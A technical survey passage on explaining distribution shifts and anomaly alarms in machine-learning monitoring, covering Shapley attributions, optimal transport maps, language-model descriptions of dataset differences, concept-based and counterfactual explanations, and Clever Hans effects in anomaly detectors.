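Suppose a tree divides mammograms by machine, and the new machine's share of images rises from 20% to 50%. The network still recommends recall for 4% of images from the old machine, but its rate for the new machine rises from 11% to 12%. The overall recall rate rises from 5.4% to 8.0%. It would have risen to 7.5% if only the machine's share had changed, and to 5.6% if only the rates within the two groups had changed. The Shapley value for the machine's share is 2.25 points. The remaining 0.35 points, or 13% of the rise, come from changes inside the groups, which ShapShift reports as unexplained by this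 tree.

For a neural network, ShapShift builds a tree whose splits keep the average prediction within each group as stable as possible between the two periods. On a small set of diabetes records, a ten-group tree built this way left 8% of the change unexplained, compared with 73% for a tree that imitated the network's predictions. Across 250 shifts between states and years in US census data, eight-group trees left less than 6% of the change unexplained on average for every type of model, including neural networks with one hidden layer. The Shapley values had a median correlation above 0.998 with the effect of reweighting the data to change one proportion at a time.

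An explanation that leaves little of a change unexplained may not be the only one. For a random forest that classified breast tumours, the average predicted rate of malignancy fell by 25 percentage points between early and later cases. ShapShift analysed each of the 100 trees in the forest, and the unexplained part ranged from 0.4% to 31%. It chose the tree with 0.4% and, from that tree, attributed most of the fall to an increase in tumours with a low score for one property of the cell nucleus. Another tree might describe the same change through a correlated property.

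These explanations show which groups grew or shrank, but not why, and a rise in recalls may or may not be justified. The census experiments also used named columns such as age and occupation, but for images an engineer would first need features that people can understand, such as breast density or sharpness.

### Finding the source and choosing a repair

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes searching the whole system around a model for the cause of a shift, using three kinds of map. The first shows how features lead to predictions and predictions to decisions, so that an alarm reaches the right team. The second gives each team a more detailed map that includes settings and faults, such as the model version or the age of the data. The third covers the outside world, for example how users' ages affect their activity.

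If a company's ranking of promotional offers shifts, Shapley values on the overall map may point to the activity features. The data team then checks its own map for parsing errors and outdated tables. If it finds no explanation there, it looks for causes in the outside world, such as a service outage that may have lowered activity. If no known cause explains the shift, the result is "cannot determine". The paper gives this example but does not test the method. The main drawback is that someone with causal knowledge has to draw the maps and keep them correct as the system changes.

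The brightness example in the first section showed that a Shapley value does not predict the gain from a repair. Leest and colleagues (2026) estimate such gains directly. They reproduce the current conditions on labelled reference data, then repeat the calculation with one fault removed. For missing data in the music service, the estimated gain in F1 score was off by 1.6 points on average, compared with 2.4 when the calculation ignored changes in the population.

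The team also followed the music service's classifier through 12 weeks of real data with five simulated faults. In week 6, joins to the user profiles failed for many subscribers, but repairing them would have helped little. A wrong mapping of payment methods mattered more. The estimates did not show a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users who left almost doubled. In week 12, replacing outdated activity data with current data would have lowered the F1 score, because the classifier would have missed more of the users about to leave.

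## How can a monitor show what has changed in a batch of inputs?

A monitor can describe how inputs have changed by comparing the new batch with the reference data, both of which it already has. This requires neither labels nor strong assumptions, whereas dividing a loss of accuracy among its causes requires one or the other. The simplest description is a list of features ranked by how much each has changed. Other methods show how groups of inputs have moved, or describe the difference in words.

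The table below shows how much the methods can disagree. Each row stands for many similar images, and all three properties are on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Reference image | Brightness | Sharpness | Noise | New image | Brightness | Sharpness | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

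Ranked by the KS statistic, noise comes first with a gap of 1, followed by sharpness with 0.5 and brightness with 0. *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (Kulinski and Inouye, 2022) calls comparing averages the de facto standard for tables of data. Here, average noise rises from 1 to 2, while average sharpness stays at 5. The averages don't show the largest change, which is that dark images have become blurred and bright ones sharper.

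### Finding a compromised sensor

A feature's relationship to the other features can also change while its own distribution stays the same. For example, an attacker might take over one sensor in a network and replay its readings from the day before. A KS test on that sensor detects no change, but the readings no longer fit those of the other sensors. *Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2021) therefore tests whether each sensor's value xⱼ still has the same distribution given all the other sensors' values.

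Their fastest method fits one model p to the reference readings and another model q to the new ones. It relies on the identity

log p(xⱼ | other values) = log p(x) − log p(other values).

The last term does not depend on xⱼ, so log p(x) and the conditional log-probability have the same slope in the direction of xⱼ. One gradient calculation therefore gives the slopes for every sensor. The test statistic for sensor j is the average squared difference between its slopes under p and q.

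The team simulated 25 sensors, one of which an attacker might control. They varied the mutual information, a measure of how well the other sensors predict the compromised one. At a value of 0.2, the method identified the compromised sensor in 96% of attacks, and 93% of the sensors it flagged were correct. At 0.01, these figures fell to 13% and 61%. Separate KS tests detected almost no attacks at any level of mutual information.

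Natural change over time also makes attacks harder to detect. On a household energy dataset, the method detected 96% of attacks when the readings were shuffled, but only 9% when they were in their original order. The 9% result came from a version that used a higher alarm threshold to allow for ordinary changes over time. With the standard threshold, the method raised an alarm on every batch in the original order, whether or not there was an attack.

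The test also needs enough related sensors. If only two sensors depend on each other and an attacker replays one of them, their readings no longer fit together, but the data may not show which sensor was replayed. A third related sensor could make that clear.

### What a domain classifier relies on

Rabanser and colleagues displayed the images that a domain classifier most confidently identified as new. Attribution methods, such as inspecting the classifier's weights or computing Shapley values, can also show which features it used.

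On the eight images, a linear classifier gives all its weight to noise. Noise separates the two sets perfectly, and sharpness does not help a linear classifier because average sharpness has not changed. A more flexible classifier could use sharpness but would not need to, because training rewards it only for telling the sets apart. An engineer could remove noise from the data and retrain the flexible classifier, so that it would have to use sharpness.

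Such attributions are harder to interpret when the inputs are raw pixels. Kulinski and Inouye trained a classifier to recognise which of five hospitals a tissue image came from, and highlighted the regions that influenced its answer. They found that the highlighted regions gave no useful insight.

### Where the new data are over-represented

The MMD test described earlier looks for the smooth function whose average differs most between two sets of data. This function, called the witness function, also shows where they differ. Up to a constant factor, its value at a point z is

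f(z) = average k(z, new inputs) − average k(z, reference inputs),

where k is the kernel. The function is positive where new inputs are over-represented and negative where reference inputs are.

For sharpness in the eight images, a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 1 gives f = 0.49 at sharpness 2 and 8, and f = −0.99 at sharpness 5. A plot of f would show the operator that low and high sharpness have replaced medium sharpness. With a bandwidth of 10, however, f is negative at all three values, so the plot would no longer indicate the new images.

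A curve like this is easy to read for one feature, but not for 32. For whole images, the monitor can instead compute f for each one and display the images with the highest values. The operator still has to interpret them, as with a domain classifier's examples.

### How the inputs would have to move

A transport map describes a shift as a rule T that moves each reference input x to T(x) so that the results resemble the new data. Many rules can do this, and optimal transport picks the one that moves the inputs least, usually measured by squared distance. This rule can be too complicated to interpret, so Kulinski and Inouye restrict the map in one of two ways. A k-sparse map can change only k features. A k-cluster map divides the inputs into k groups and moves every member of a group by the same amount.

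To find the groups, the method first pairs each reference input with a new one by optimal transport, then clusters the pairs. Clustering the two datasets separately could produce groups that do not correspond. The share of the shift that a map explains is

1 − W²(T(reference), new) / W²(reference, new),

where W² is the average squared distance between partners under the best pairing. For the eight images, W² is 10, of which sharpness contributes 3² = 9 and noise 1² = 1. A single movement for all images can only add 1 to the noise, which explains 10% of the shift. With two clusters, the map explains all of it: dark images lose 3 points of sharpness, bright images gain 3, and all gain 1 point of noise. The operator can increase k until the explained share is high enough, at the cost of a longer explanation.

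Kulinski and Inouye compared the records of men and women in US census data, using age, years of education and income. Income stood out in both a comparison of averages and a domain classifier. In a map with four clusters, the income gap was widest among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where nearly 100% of the men had a high income, compared with 38% of the women. However, the method formed the clusters partly by income, which may be why almost all the men in this one were high earners.

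For text, a map that changes only a few words may explain very little of the shift. The same team compared online comments about women with comments about men, representing each comment by its words. Changing the ten most useful words by a fixed amount explained 2.8% of the difference, and letting the change depend on the rest of the comment raised this to 16.8%.

For images, the team trained a network to redraw a tissue image from one hospital in the style of another. Comparing the original with the redrawn version clearly showed that staining levels differed between hospitals, which was only faintly apparent from unpaired images. However, an image generator may be better at changing style than content. One that the team tried on photographs of faces failed to turn people wearing hats into bald people.

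### Dividing the distance among features

The pairing from optimal transport can also support an attribution. Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, divide the Wasserstein distance among pairs of inputs and then among features. In the common version with squared distances, the share of feature i is

Σ γₖₗ (xₖᵢ − yₗᵢ)² / W², summed over all pairs,

where γₖₗ is the weight of the pair formed by reference input k and new input l. The shares add up to 1. The same calculation can show which inputs contribute most.

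For the eight images, sharpness receives 90% and noise 10%. Like the distance, these shares depend on the units. If the monitor recorded noise in units ten times smaller, noise would move by 10 instead of 1 and receive 92%. So engineers often rescale the features to the same standard deviation first, although this scaling is also a choice.

| Method | Brightness | Sharpness | Noise | What an operator would read |
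|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS statistic | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Noise changed most, then sharpness |
| Linear domain classifier, share of weight | 0% | 0% | 100% | The new images are noisier |
| Wasserstein attribution | 0% | 90% | 10% | Sharpness moved most |
| Transport with two clusters | 0 | −3 if dark, +3 if bright | +1 | Dark images are blurrier, bright ones sharper, all slightly noisier |

All four readings are correct. An engineer who saw only the classifier's weights might clean a sensor and overlook a focusing fault.

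Naumann and colleagues also tested attributions on real changes of known size. They compared sensor readings taken some hours apart on the same days to measure how much each sensor's reading changed. They then gave each method readings from unmatched days. The table shows the cosine similarity between the attributions and the true changes, where 1 is a perfect match. The sensor rows use readings taken six hours apart, and the last row compares features of tissue samples under two different stains.

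| Data | Equal blame for all features | Difference in averages | Linear classifier, squared weights | Wasserstein attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Electricity | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Household appliances | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Tissue samples | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.99 |

On the electricity data, attributing the change equally to every feature worked better than the standard Wasserstein attribution. A variant that pairs every reference input equally with every new one reached 0.98 on that data but only 0.69 on the appliances data, and an engineer would not know in advance which method to choose. The experiment also defines the correct attribution as the amount of movement, which favours methods based on transport. A classifier that finds the most reliable sign of a change may be useful for other purposes.

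### When features are correlated

The classifier's low scores are partly due to correlation. Suppose brightness and contrast are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. If only their averages change, the best linear classifier has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹δ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix and δ the change in the averages. If brightness rises by 1 and contrast stays the same, the weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.8. The classifier uses contrast because it indicates how bright an image would have been before the change. Measured by squared weights, contrast receives 39% of the blame although its distribution has not changed.

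Now suppose that brightness rises by 1 and contrast by 0.8. The classifier's weights are then in the ratio 1 to 0, so they attribute none of the shift to contrast, although it has changed. The rise in contrast is what the rise in brightness predicts, so it gives the classifier no further evidence. Wasserstein attribution gives contrast 0% in the first case and 39% in the second, whereas the classifier's weights attribute part of the shift to contrast only in the first case.

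An engineer cannot tell from the data alone which answer is more useful. A brighter lamp may have raised both properties, in which case one repair is enough, or someone may have changed two settings. The engineer needs to know how the equipment works to tell which happened.

Two equally accurate classifiers can rely on different features when the features carry the same information. Naumann and colleagues describe a framework by Babbar and colleagues that samples importance scores from many well-performing models. If a feature's scores vary widely, the engineer has reason not to trust the ranking from any single model.

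### Describing a difference in words

A language model can suggest differences that nobody has defined as features. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) show GPT-3 five texts from each of two sets and ask how the sets differ. They repeat this with other samples to collect 60 candidate descriptions, such as "is longer in sentence length". A second model, the verifier, compares 400 random pairs of texts, one from each set, and judges which text fits each description better. The system ranks the descriptions by how often the verifier picks the text from the set the description is meant to fit.

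On 54 pairs of text sets, a smaller GPT-3 without special training or a verifier had a close match to the human description among its top five answers in 7% of cases. Training it for the task and adding the verifier raised this to 61%, and a larger GPT-3 reached 76%. The system also exposed a misunderstanding about a well-known dataset. Several research teams had used the dataset to test whether a model can recognise subjective language, but its creators had built it by contrasting film reviews with plot summaries.

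*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does the same for images with a method called VisDiff. One model captions 20 images from each set, and GPT-4 proposes differences based on the captions. CLIP, a vision-language model, then scores how well every image fits each proposal, and VisDiff ranks the proposals by how well these scores separate the two sets. On 50 pairs of sets with subtle differences, such as people doing yoga and people meditating in the mountains, the top answer was right 61% of the time, and one of the top five was right 80%.

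These sets were pure, which is rare in monitoring. In a separate test on the subtle pairs, the accuracy of the top answer fell from 63% to 49% when about 30% of the images in each set came from the other. A fault that affects 2% of a batch would be even harder to identify, because a sample of 20 images would often contain no example of it.

Dunlap and colleagues also compared ImageNet with ImageNetV2, a later collection meant to reproduce it. Classifiers are 11 to 14% less accurate on ImageNetV2. VisDiff's top description of the newer images was "photos taken from Instagram". This is plausible because some of them date from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram was growing quickly, and all the original images are older. However, the description does not show that the Instagram style caused the lower accuracy.

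Many true descriptions are irrelevant to the operator, so the later system in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also takes a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. Stating the goal made the system correct 12% more often in tests on artificial texts that differed in two ways, only one of them relevant. An engineer could set a goal of finding differences in image quality rather than in the patients' ages.

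Even with a stated goal, it is still unclear what counts as a large difference in text. In *Beyond One Output*, a 2026 study of how people compare language-model outputs, participants had no common measure of similarity. One asked whether stories with different plots are similar if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido.

### Why a description needs fresh data

A description can overfit the data it came from, just as a learned kernel can. If nothing has changed and a language model searches 1,000 independent properties for differences, there is a 63% chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.001. The model will tend to propose that property because it stands out, and testing it on the same inputs will seem to confirm the change. On new inputs, the same property has only a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level.

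The 2023 paper by Zhong and colleagues therefore splits each set of texts in half. The system proposes and filters descriptions using one half, and human raters check a random sample of the other. VisDiff removes descriptions that fail a t-test at the 5% level, but the tested images include those used to generate the proposals. This reuse matters less when the proposals come from a tiny part of a large dataset. Dunlap and colleagues did use fresh data when they compared two versions of an image generator. VisDiff proposed that the newer version produced more vibrant colours, and that version's average colour saturation was higher on both the original prompts (112.6 against 110.5) and prompts from another collection (98.0 against 93.5).

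A monitor could generate descriptions of a change from one day's inputs and test them on the next day's. If the change lasted only one day, the engineer would have to hold back part of that day's inputs for testing instead. Even on fresh data, testing 60 descriptions requires a Bonferroni correction, which sets the significance level for each at 0.08%.

### Concepts from inside a network

A monitor can also describe changes using a set of concepts prepared before any data arrive. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) breaks CLIP's representation of an image into contributions from neuron-head pairs. Each pair consists of a neuron in the last convolutional layers and an attention head, a unit that combines information from different parts of the image. Each pair's contribution lies roughly along one direction in the space CLIP uses for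 both images and text, so one can find the pairs whose directions are closest to a word such as "yellow".

The researchers applied this to photographs of cars from different years. For each concept, they took the five closest pairs, measured their share of the network's output, and compared it with the true proportion of matching cars in each year. The average correlation across the applicable years was 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible". These results suggest that the scores can follow a trend, but they don't show that the scores give the actual percentage of yellow cars. The researchers reported only these two concepts, and many of the pairs respond to more than one concept.

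For text, recent work uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any one input. Training tends to make each feature respond to a single recognisable concept. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) passes texts through the language model Llama 3.3 and records which of 65,536 features each text activates. It then subtracts each feature's frequency in one set of texts from its frequency in the other and lists the largest differences. A language model names each feature in advance by comparing phrases that activate it with phrases that do not.

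On texts with known differences, the top five features scored 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tone, where 1 means a match with the true difference and 0.5 means related to it. When the team compared answers from different language models, the method found larger differences than systems that relied on a language model throughout, which cost two to eight times as much. For instance, xAI's Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other models. The team worked mainly with models' answers, but the same calculation applies to users' prompts. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that small shifts in prompts, which sparse autoencoders can detect, may lower a language model's performance.

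Sparse features can also make a shift easier to locate. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), a study of how training on one task affects others, found that the most shifted 1% of sparse features captured more of the total change than the most shifted 1% of a network's raw activations, where the change was spread out.

Because the features exist before the comparison, the data being tested do not influence which hypotheses the monitor considers. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends pairing such features with statistical tests designed for very many hypotheses. Testing so many hypotheses requires a strict threshold for each. Jiang and colleagues had names for 61,521 features, so a Bonferroni correction would set the significance level for each at about 0.00008%. If each set had 1,000 texts and a feature appeared in 10% of the reference texts, it would have to appear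 in about 17.6% of the new texts to be significant, compared with 12.8% for a single test.

Even a valid test shows only that a numbered feature has become more common, and the feature's name may be wrong. Jiang and colleagues therefore had a language model rename the 200 most changed features before summarising them, and also used a language model to check whether each text had the property described. An engineer can do the same on a small scale by reading a few dozen of the texts that activate the feature.

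## How can a monitor show why one input was flagged?

When a monitor flags a single input, it has only that input, its anomaly score and the reference data to explain the alarm, whereas for a changed batch it can compare many new inputs with many old ones. Most explanations attribute the score to the input's features. Others use counterfactuals, similar normal inputs, or concepts such as "furry dog skin".

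### Two ordinary readings that disagree

Suppose an engine has two temperature sensors. After rescaling, their readings a and b each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Sensor A now reads 1 and sensor B reads −1. Neither value is unusual, since about 32% of a sensor's normal readings lie at least this far from the mean. But the squared Mahalanobis distance of the pair is

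(a² + b² − 1.8ab) / 0.19 = (1 + 1 + 1.8) / 0.19 = 20.

If the readings follow a Gaussian distribution, about one normal pair in 22,000 has a distance this large. If both sensors read 1, the distance is 1.05, which 59% of normal pairs exceed. An alarm threshold of 6 causes false alarms on 5% of normal pairs.

A monitor that lists features with unusual values would have nothing to list for the pair (1, −1). Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, use Shapley values instead, with each feature's mean as its typical value. The number of combinations normally doubles with every added feature, but they prove that for this score the share of feature k is simply

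φₖ = (xₖ − μₖ) Σ ωₖⱼ (xⱼ − μⱼ), summed over all features j,

where μ contains the means and ω the entries of the inverse covariance matrix. Each sensor receives 10 of the 20. This is correct arithmetic, but an engineer who reads "sensor A 50%, sensor B 50%" may look for two faults and find two normal readings.

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser also calculate how much of the distance comes from pairs of features. Here the pair accounts for 18.9 and each sensor alone for 0.5. A monitor could therefore report that the sensors' readings are inconsistent, but not which sensor is faulty.

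### What counts as typical

Now suppose A reads 2 and B reads 1, which gives a squared distance of 7.4. The formula assigns 11.6 to A and −4.2 to B. B's share is negative because its high reading makes A's high reading less surprising. If B read 0, the squared distance would rise to 21.

Setting a feature to its mean is equivalent to leaving it out only if the feature is uncorrelated with those that remain. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser's remark that the two are equivalent therefore doesn't hold for correlated features. For example, a reading of 2 from sensor A has a squared distance of 4 when the other reading is left out, but 21 when the other reading is set to its mean. The extra 17 arises because the correlation makes that mean unlikely alongside a reading of 2 from sensor A.

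*On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2020) avoids this by giving the missing features whatever nearby values make the anomaly score lowest. When A is 2, the best value for B is 1.8, which gives a distance of 4. If the search can reach such values, the shares become 5.2 for A and 2.2 for B. B's reading therefore raises the score under this baseline but lowers it under the other.

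Takeishi and Kawahara tested which baseline finds real faults by altering one feature of a normal data point, usually by one to two standard deviations, and checking how highly each method ranked that feature. The table shows the average of 1/rank over 100 trials, so a method scores 1 if it always ranked the altered feature first and 0.5 if it always ranked it second. The detector was a mixture of Gaussian distributions.

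| Dataset | Features | Baseline: cluster centres | Baseline: nearest normal points | Baseline: lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid | 6 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Network attacks | 10 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Lymph nodes | 59 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Musk molecules | 166 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Heart rhythm | 274 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The lowest-score baseline was best on five datasets and worst on the sixth. Nearest normal points worked well except on the lymph node data, whose features are all yes-or-no values. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) also chooses reference data that resemble the anomaly. For example, an engineer might compare a winter evening's electricity use with that of other winter evenings. The explanation should include the comparison, because "high for a winter evening"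 and "high for the year" are different findings.

### Reconstruction errors and heatmaps

An autoencoder's anomaly score is a sum of squared errors, one per feature, but these errors can be misleading as an attribution because one faulty feature can spoil the reconstruction of others. Suppose sensor A fails and reads 3 while sensor B correctly reads 0. An autoencoder that has learned that the sensors agree may reconstruct both readings as 1.5. Each then has a squared error of 2.25, so the working sensor contributes as much to the score as the faulty one.

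Takeishi and Kawahara warn about this effect, but it mattered little in their experiments. With an autoencoder as the detector, the plain errors ranked the altered feature about as well as Shapley values with the lowest-score baseline (both averaged about 0.72). They suspect that simple methods did well because the alterations were independent of the rest of the data.

For images, a monitor can display an attribution as a heatmap. The simplest kind shows the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel rather than how much the pixel contributed to it. For the pair (2, 0), the distance is very sensitive to B's reading, even though B is at its mean and has a Shapley value of 0.

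Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score backwards through the network, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its value, they receive 6 and 2. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) adapts the method to three families of detectors. For a detector based on distances to reference images, the adapted method divides the score among those images, giving the closest ones the most, then divides each image's share among pixels in proportion to their squared differences. This takes one backward pass, whereas Shapley values for thousands of pixels would usually require sampling.

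### Concepts

A heatmap shows where in an image a detector found something, but not what it found. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2022) describes images by concepts, which are directions in the feature space of one of the network's layers. An image's score for a concept is the largest match between that direction and any patch of the image.

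To check that the concepts are sufficient, the method rebuilds the layer's features from the concept scores alone and runs the rest of the network and the detector on the result. If A is the detector's original AUROC and A′ the AUROC with rebuilt features, the detection completeness is

(A′ − 0.5) / (A − 0.5).

A detector whose AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.88 has a completeness of 0.95. Training also rewards concepts whose scores differ clearly between flagged and accepted images.

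The team explained five detectors, including softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores, for a network that recognises 50 kinds of animal. Concepts learned only to explain the classifier preserved about 98% of its accuracy above chance, but their detection completeness was 0.67 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 to 0.97 for concepts learned for the detectors. Concepts that explain why a network answered "collie" may therefore not explain well why a monitor flagged the image.

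For images classified as collies, the most important concepts were "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face". The energy detector accepted one image from a dataset of places because it scored as high for "furry dog skin" as a normal collie image. The image did show such fur, and Choi and colleagues call the mistake understandable. For dolphins, one of the two main concepts was "wavy surface of the sea". They consider this consistent with human intuition, but it also suggests that the monitor might flag a dolphin in an aquarium.

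The researchers chose the names by interpreting example images, and completeness does not measure whether those names are accurate. The method also needs a collection of OOD images for training, and the researchers did not test the explanations on users.

### Counterfactuals and nearest examples

For the sensor readings (1, −1) and a threshold of 6, the smallest change that would prevent the alarm moves A to about 0.55 and B to about −0.55. Lowering A alone to 0.07 would also prevent it. Either counterfactual shows that the readings need to be closer together, which a list of two equal shares does not. But neither estimates the true temperature. If B is right, A's expected reading is −0.9, well below 0.07.

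Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, build the anomaly score itself from counterfactuals. Their idea is that unfamiliar inputs tend to lie near the boundaries between a network's classes. For an input with features z, the method finds a counterfactual c_y for every class y other than the predicted one and calculates

S = average over y of ‖c_y − z‖ / ‖z − μ‖,

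where μ is the mean of the training features. A low S leads to an alarm. With three classes, counterfactuals at distances 4 and 6, and a distance of 10 to the mean, S is 0.5. If the counterfactuals were at distances 1 and 3, S would be 0.2.

An exact search for the boundary would be slow, so one version uses the nearest training example from each other class. Another starts from such an example and copies only some of its features. For each dataset, the table compares the better version with whichever of eight earlier methods had the lowest FPR95, averaged over four sets of OOD images.

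| Familiar images | FPR95, counterfactuals | FPR95, best earlier method | AUROC, counterfactuals | AUROC, same earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25.8% | 23.8% | 93.5% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.8% | 50.5% | 97.1% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | 33.6% | 35.0% | 92.6% | 90.2% |

The large gain on CIFAR-100 is hard to explain. Stoica and colleagues suggest that more classes provide more boundaries to measure, but ImageNet-200 has twice as many classes and showed only a small gain. Using 25 of CIFAR-100's classes instead of all 100 also raised the FPR95 by only about one percentage point. Performance also varied between sets of OOD images. On ImageNet-200, the method missed 1.6% of one set and 73.6% of another, whose classes are similar to the familiar ones.

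To explain an alarm, the method shows the closest training images from the predicted class and from the other classes. In one example, a network trained on the digits 0 to 5 classified an 8 as a 3. The nearest training images were 2s, and the 8 did not look much like any of them, which suggests a new kind of input. In another example, the network mistook an oddly written 5 for a 0, but the nearest images were other 5s. An operator could conclude that the input was a known digit in an unusual style.

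The explanation is partly faithful by construction, because the score consists of distances to counterfactuals. In the nearest-example version, the explanation shows the closest image from each other class, which is the counterfactual used in the score. But it also shows images from the predicted class that played no part in the score, and it omits the distance to the mean, which is one of the score's components. If the method copies only some features, its counterfactual may not correspond to any real image.

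Another limitation is that these counterfactuals show what would have changed the network's class, while the operator wants to know what would have prevented the alarm. An input moved exactly onto the boundary of another class would be at distance zero from that class, but the detector might rate it as even less familiar.

### Right for the wrong reasons

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's unintended gestures. Kauffmann, Ruff and their co-authors looked for similar behaviour in detectors. They used photographs of 15 kinds of industrial products and materials, and people had marked every defect in the photographs. Their Clever Hans score is the AUROC minus the similarity between the heatmap and the marked defect, with both measured on a scale up to 100.

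The highest score was 76, for a one-class network that detected faulty toothbrushes with an AUROC of 96.4 but whose heatmaps had a similarity of only about 20 to the marked defects. On open zippers, the network relied mostly on the border between the fabric and the background. An autoencoder flagged a badly contaminated bottle because of fine details near the bottle's edge. A detector based on distances in pixel space flagged wood with holes mainly because of the grain. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) shows the same error for wood with a liquid stain.

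Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these errors to the detectors' structure, which more data would not fix. In high dimensions, distances between images become so similar that the pixel-based detector in effect measures how much an image differs from the average one, and wood grain differs from the average everywhere. The autoencoder happened to reconstruct the contamination more easily than some normal parts of the bottle.

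A high Clever Hans score may also mean that the heatmap is wrong and the detector is right. Using a heatmap to predict a failure and then testing the prediction gives stronger evidence. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) does this for a simple detector that compares pixels with those of the nearest reference images. The heatmaps mostly covered the real defects, but part of the detector's score came from the background. Separating the score by spatial frequency showed that this part came from very fine detail.

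The team then shrank the photographs with a better method that smooths out such detail. The detector's average F1 score across five products fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. The new images lowered every anomaly score, so an operator would have received fewer alarms just as the detector became less reliable. Recalibrating the threshold might have recovered part of the loss. Adding a blur layer in front of the detector to remove the fine detail gave an F1 score of 0.94 with the old images and 0.93 with the new ones. The score of PatchCore, a more advanced detector, also fell from 0.92 to 0.85, and a blur layer raised it to 0.96.

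### Testing the explanation itself

A heatmap that outlines the objects in an image can look convincing regardless of what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes replacing the network's weights with random ones and computing the heatmap again. If the heatmap hardly changes, it cannot explain what the network learned. The gradient of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with respect to the inputs is (w₁, w₂), for example, so changing the weights changes the explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that many methods fail such basic tests on classifiers.

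However, a heatmap can pass this test without being accurate. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that a noisy heatmap scores well because it changes a great deal when the weights do. If the test randomises only the top layers, much of the activity in the lower layers stays the same, so a good heatmap should stay partly the same too. For anomaly detectors that have no weights to randomise, an engineer could replace the reference images and check that the heatmap changes.

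Another test is to repair the highlighted part of the input and score the whole input again. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) replaces the highlighted parts of a sound recording with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. If the explanation is right, the anomaly score should fall. The test may favour maps of reconstruction error, since these highlight the parts that the replacement changes most.

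Even with two sensors, the result depends on the replacement value. Setting A to its mean lowers the distance of the pair (1, −1) from 20 to 5.3, while setting A to −0.9 lowers the distance to 1. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that established tests can disagree about whether the same explanation is faithful, partly because they make different assumptions about what the explanation means.

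A description of an anomaly in words is less likely to be wrong if it is vague. *AnomalyJev* (2026) checked each claim in 11,586 descriptions of image anomalies written by vision-language models. Models specialised in anomalies had only slightly higher average faithfulness than general ones (0.50 against 0.44). AnomalyGPT ranked first largely because its templated answers contained few details that could be wrong. *AnomalyJev* therefore also measures completeness, which penalises answers such as "an anomaly at the left of the image".

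### Do explanations stay faithful as data drift?

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) studied isolation forests on card transactions with 376 features. He trained one forest on the first 60% of the data and divided the rest into four consecutive windows. In each window, 54% to 70% of the features had shifted significantly, but he found no significant change in the relation between features and fraud.

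The explanation method, ExIFFI, follows an input down each tree and credits every split to the feature it used. A split counts for more if it separates the input from many others. For example, a split that leaves the input with 2 of 200 training points gets a weight of 100. To test an explanation, Ozechi replaced the five highest-ranked features with their training medians and measured the relative change in the anomaly score. The table shows the average change.

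| Forest trained on | Source of the explanation | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | same forest | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Window 1 | same forest | 3.3% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Window 4 | same forest | 3.1% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All data up to each window | same forest | 3.6% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
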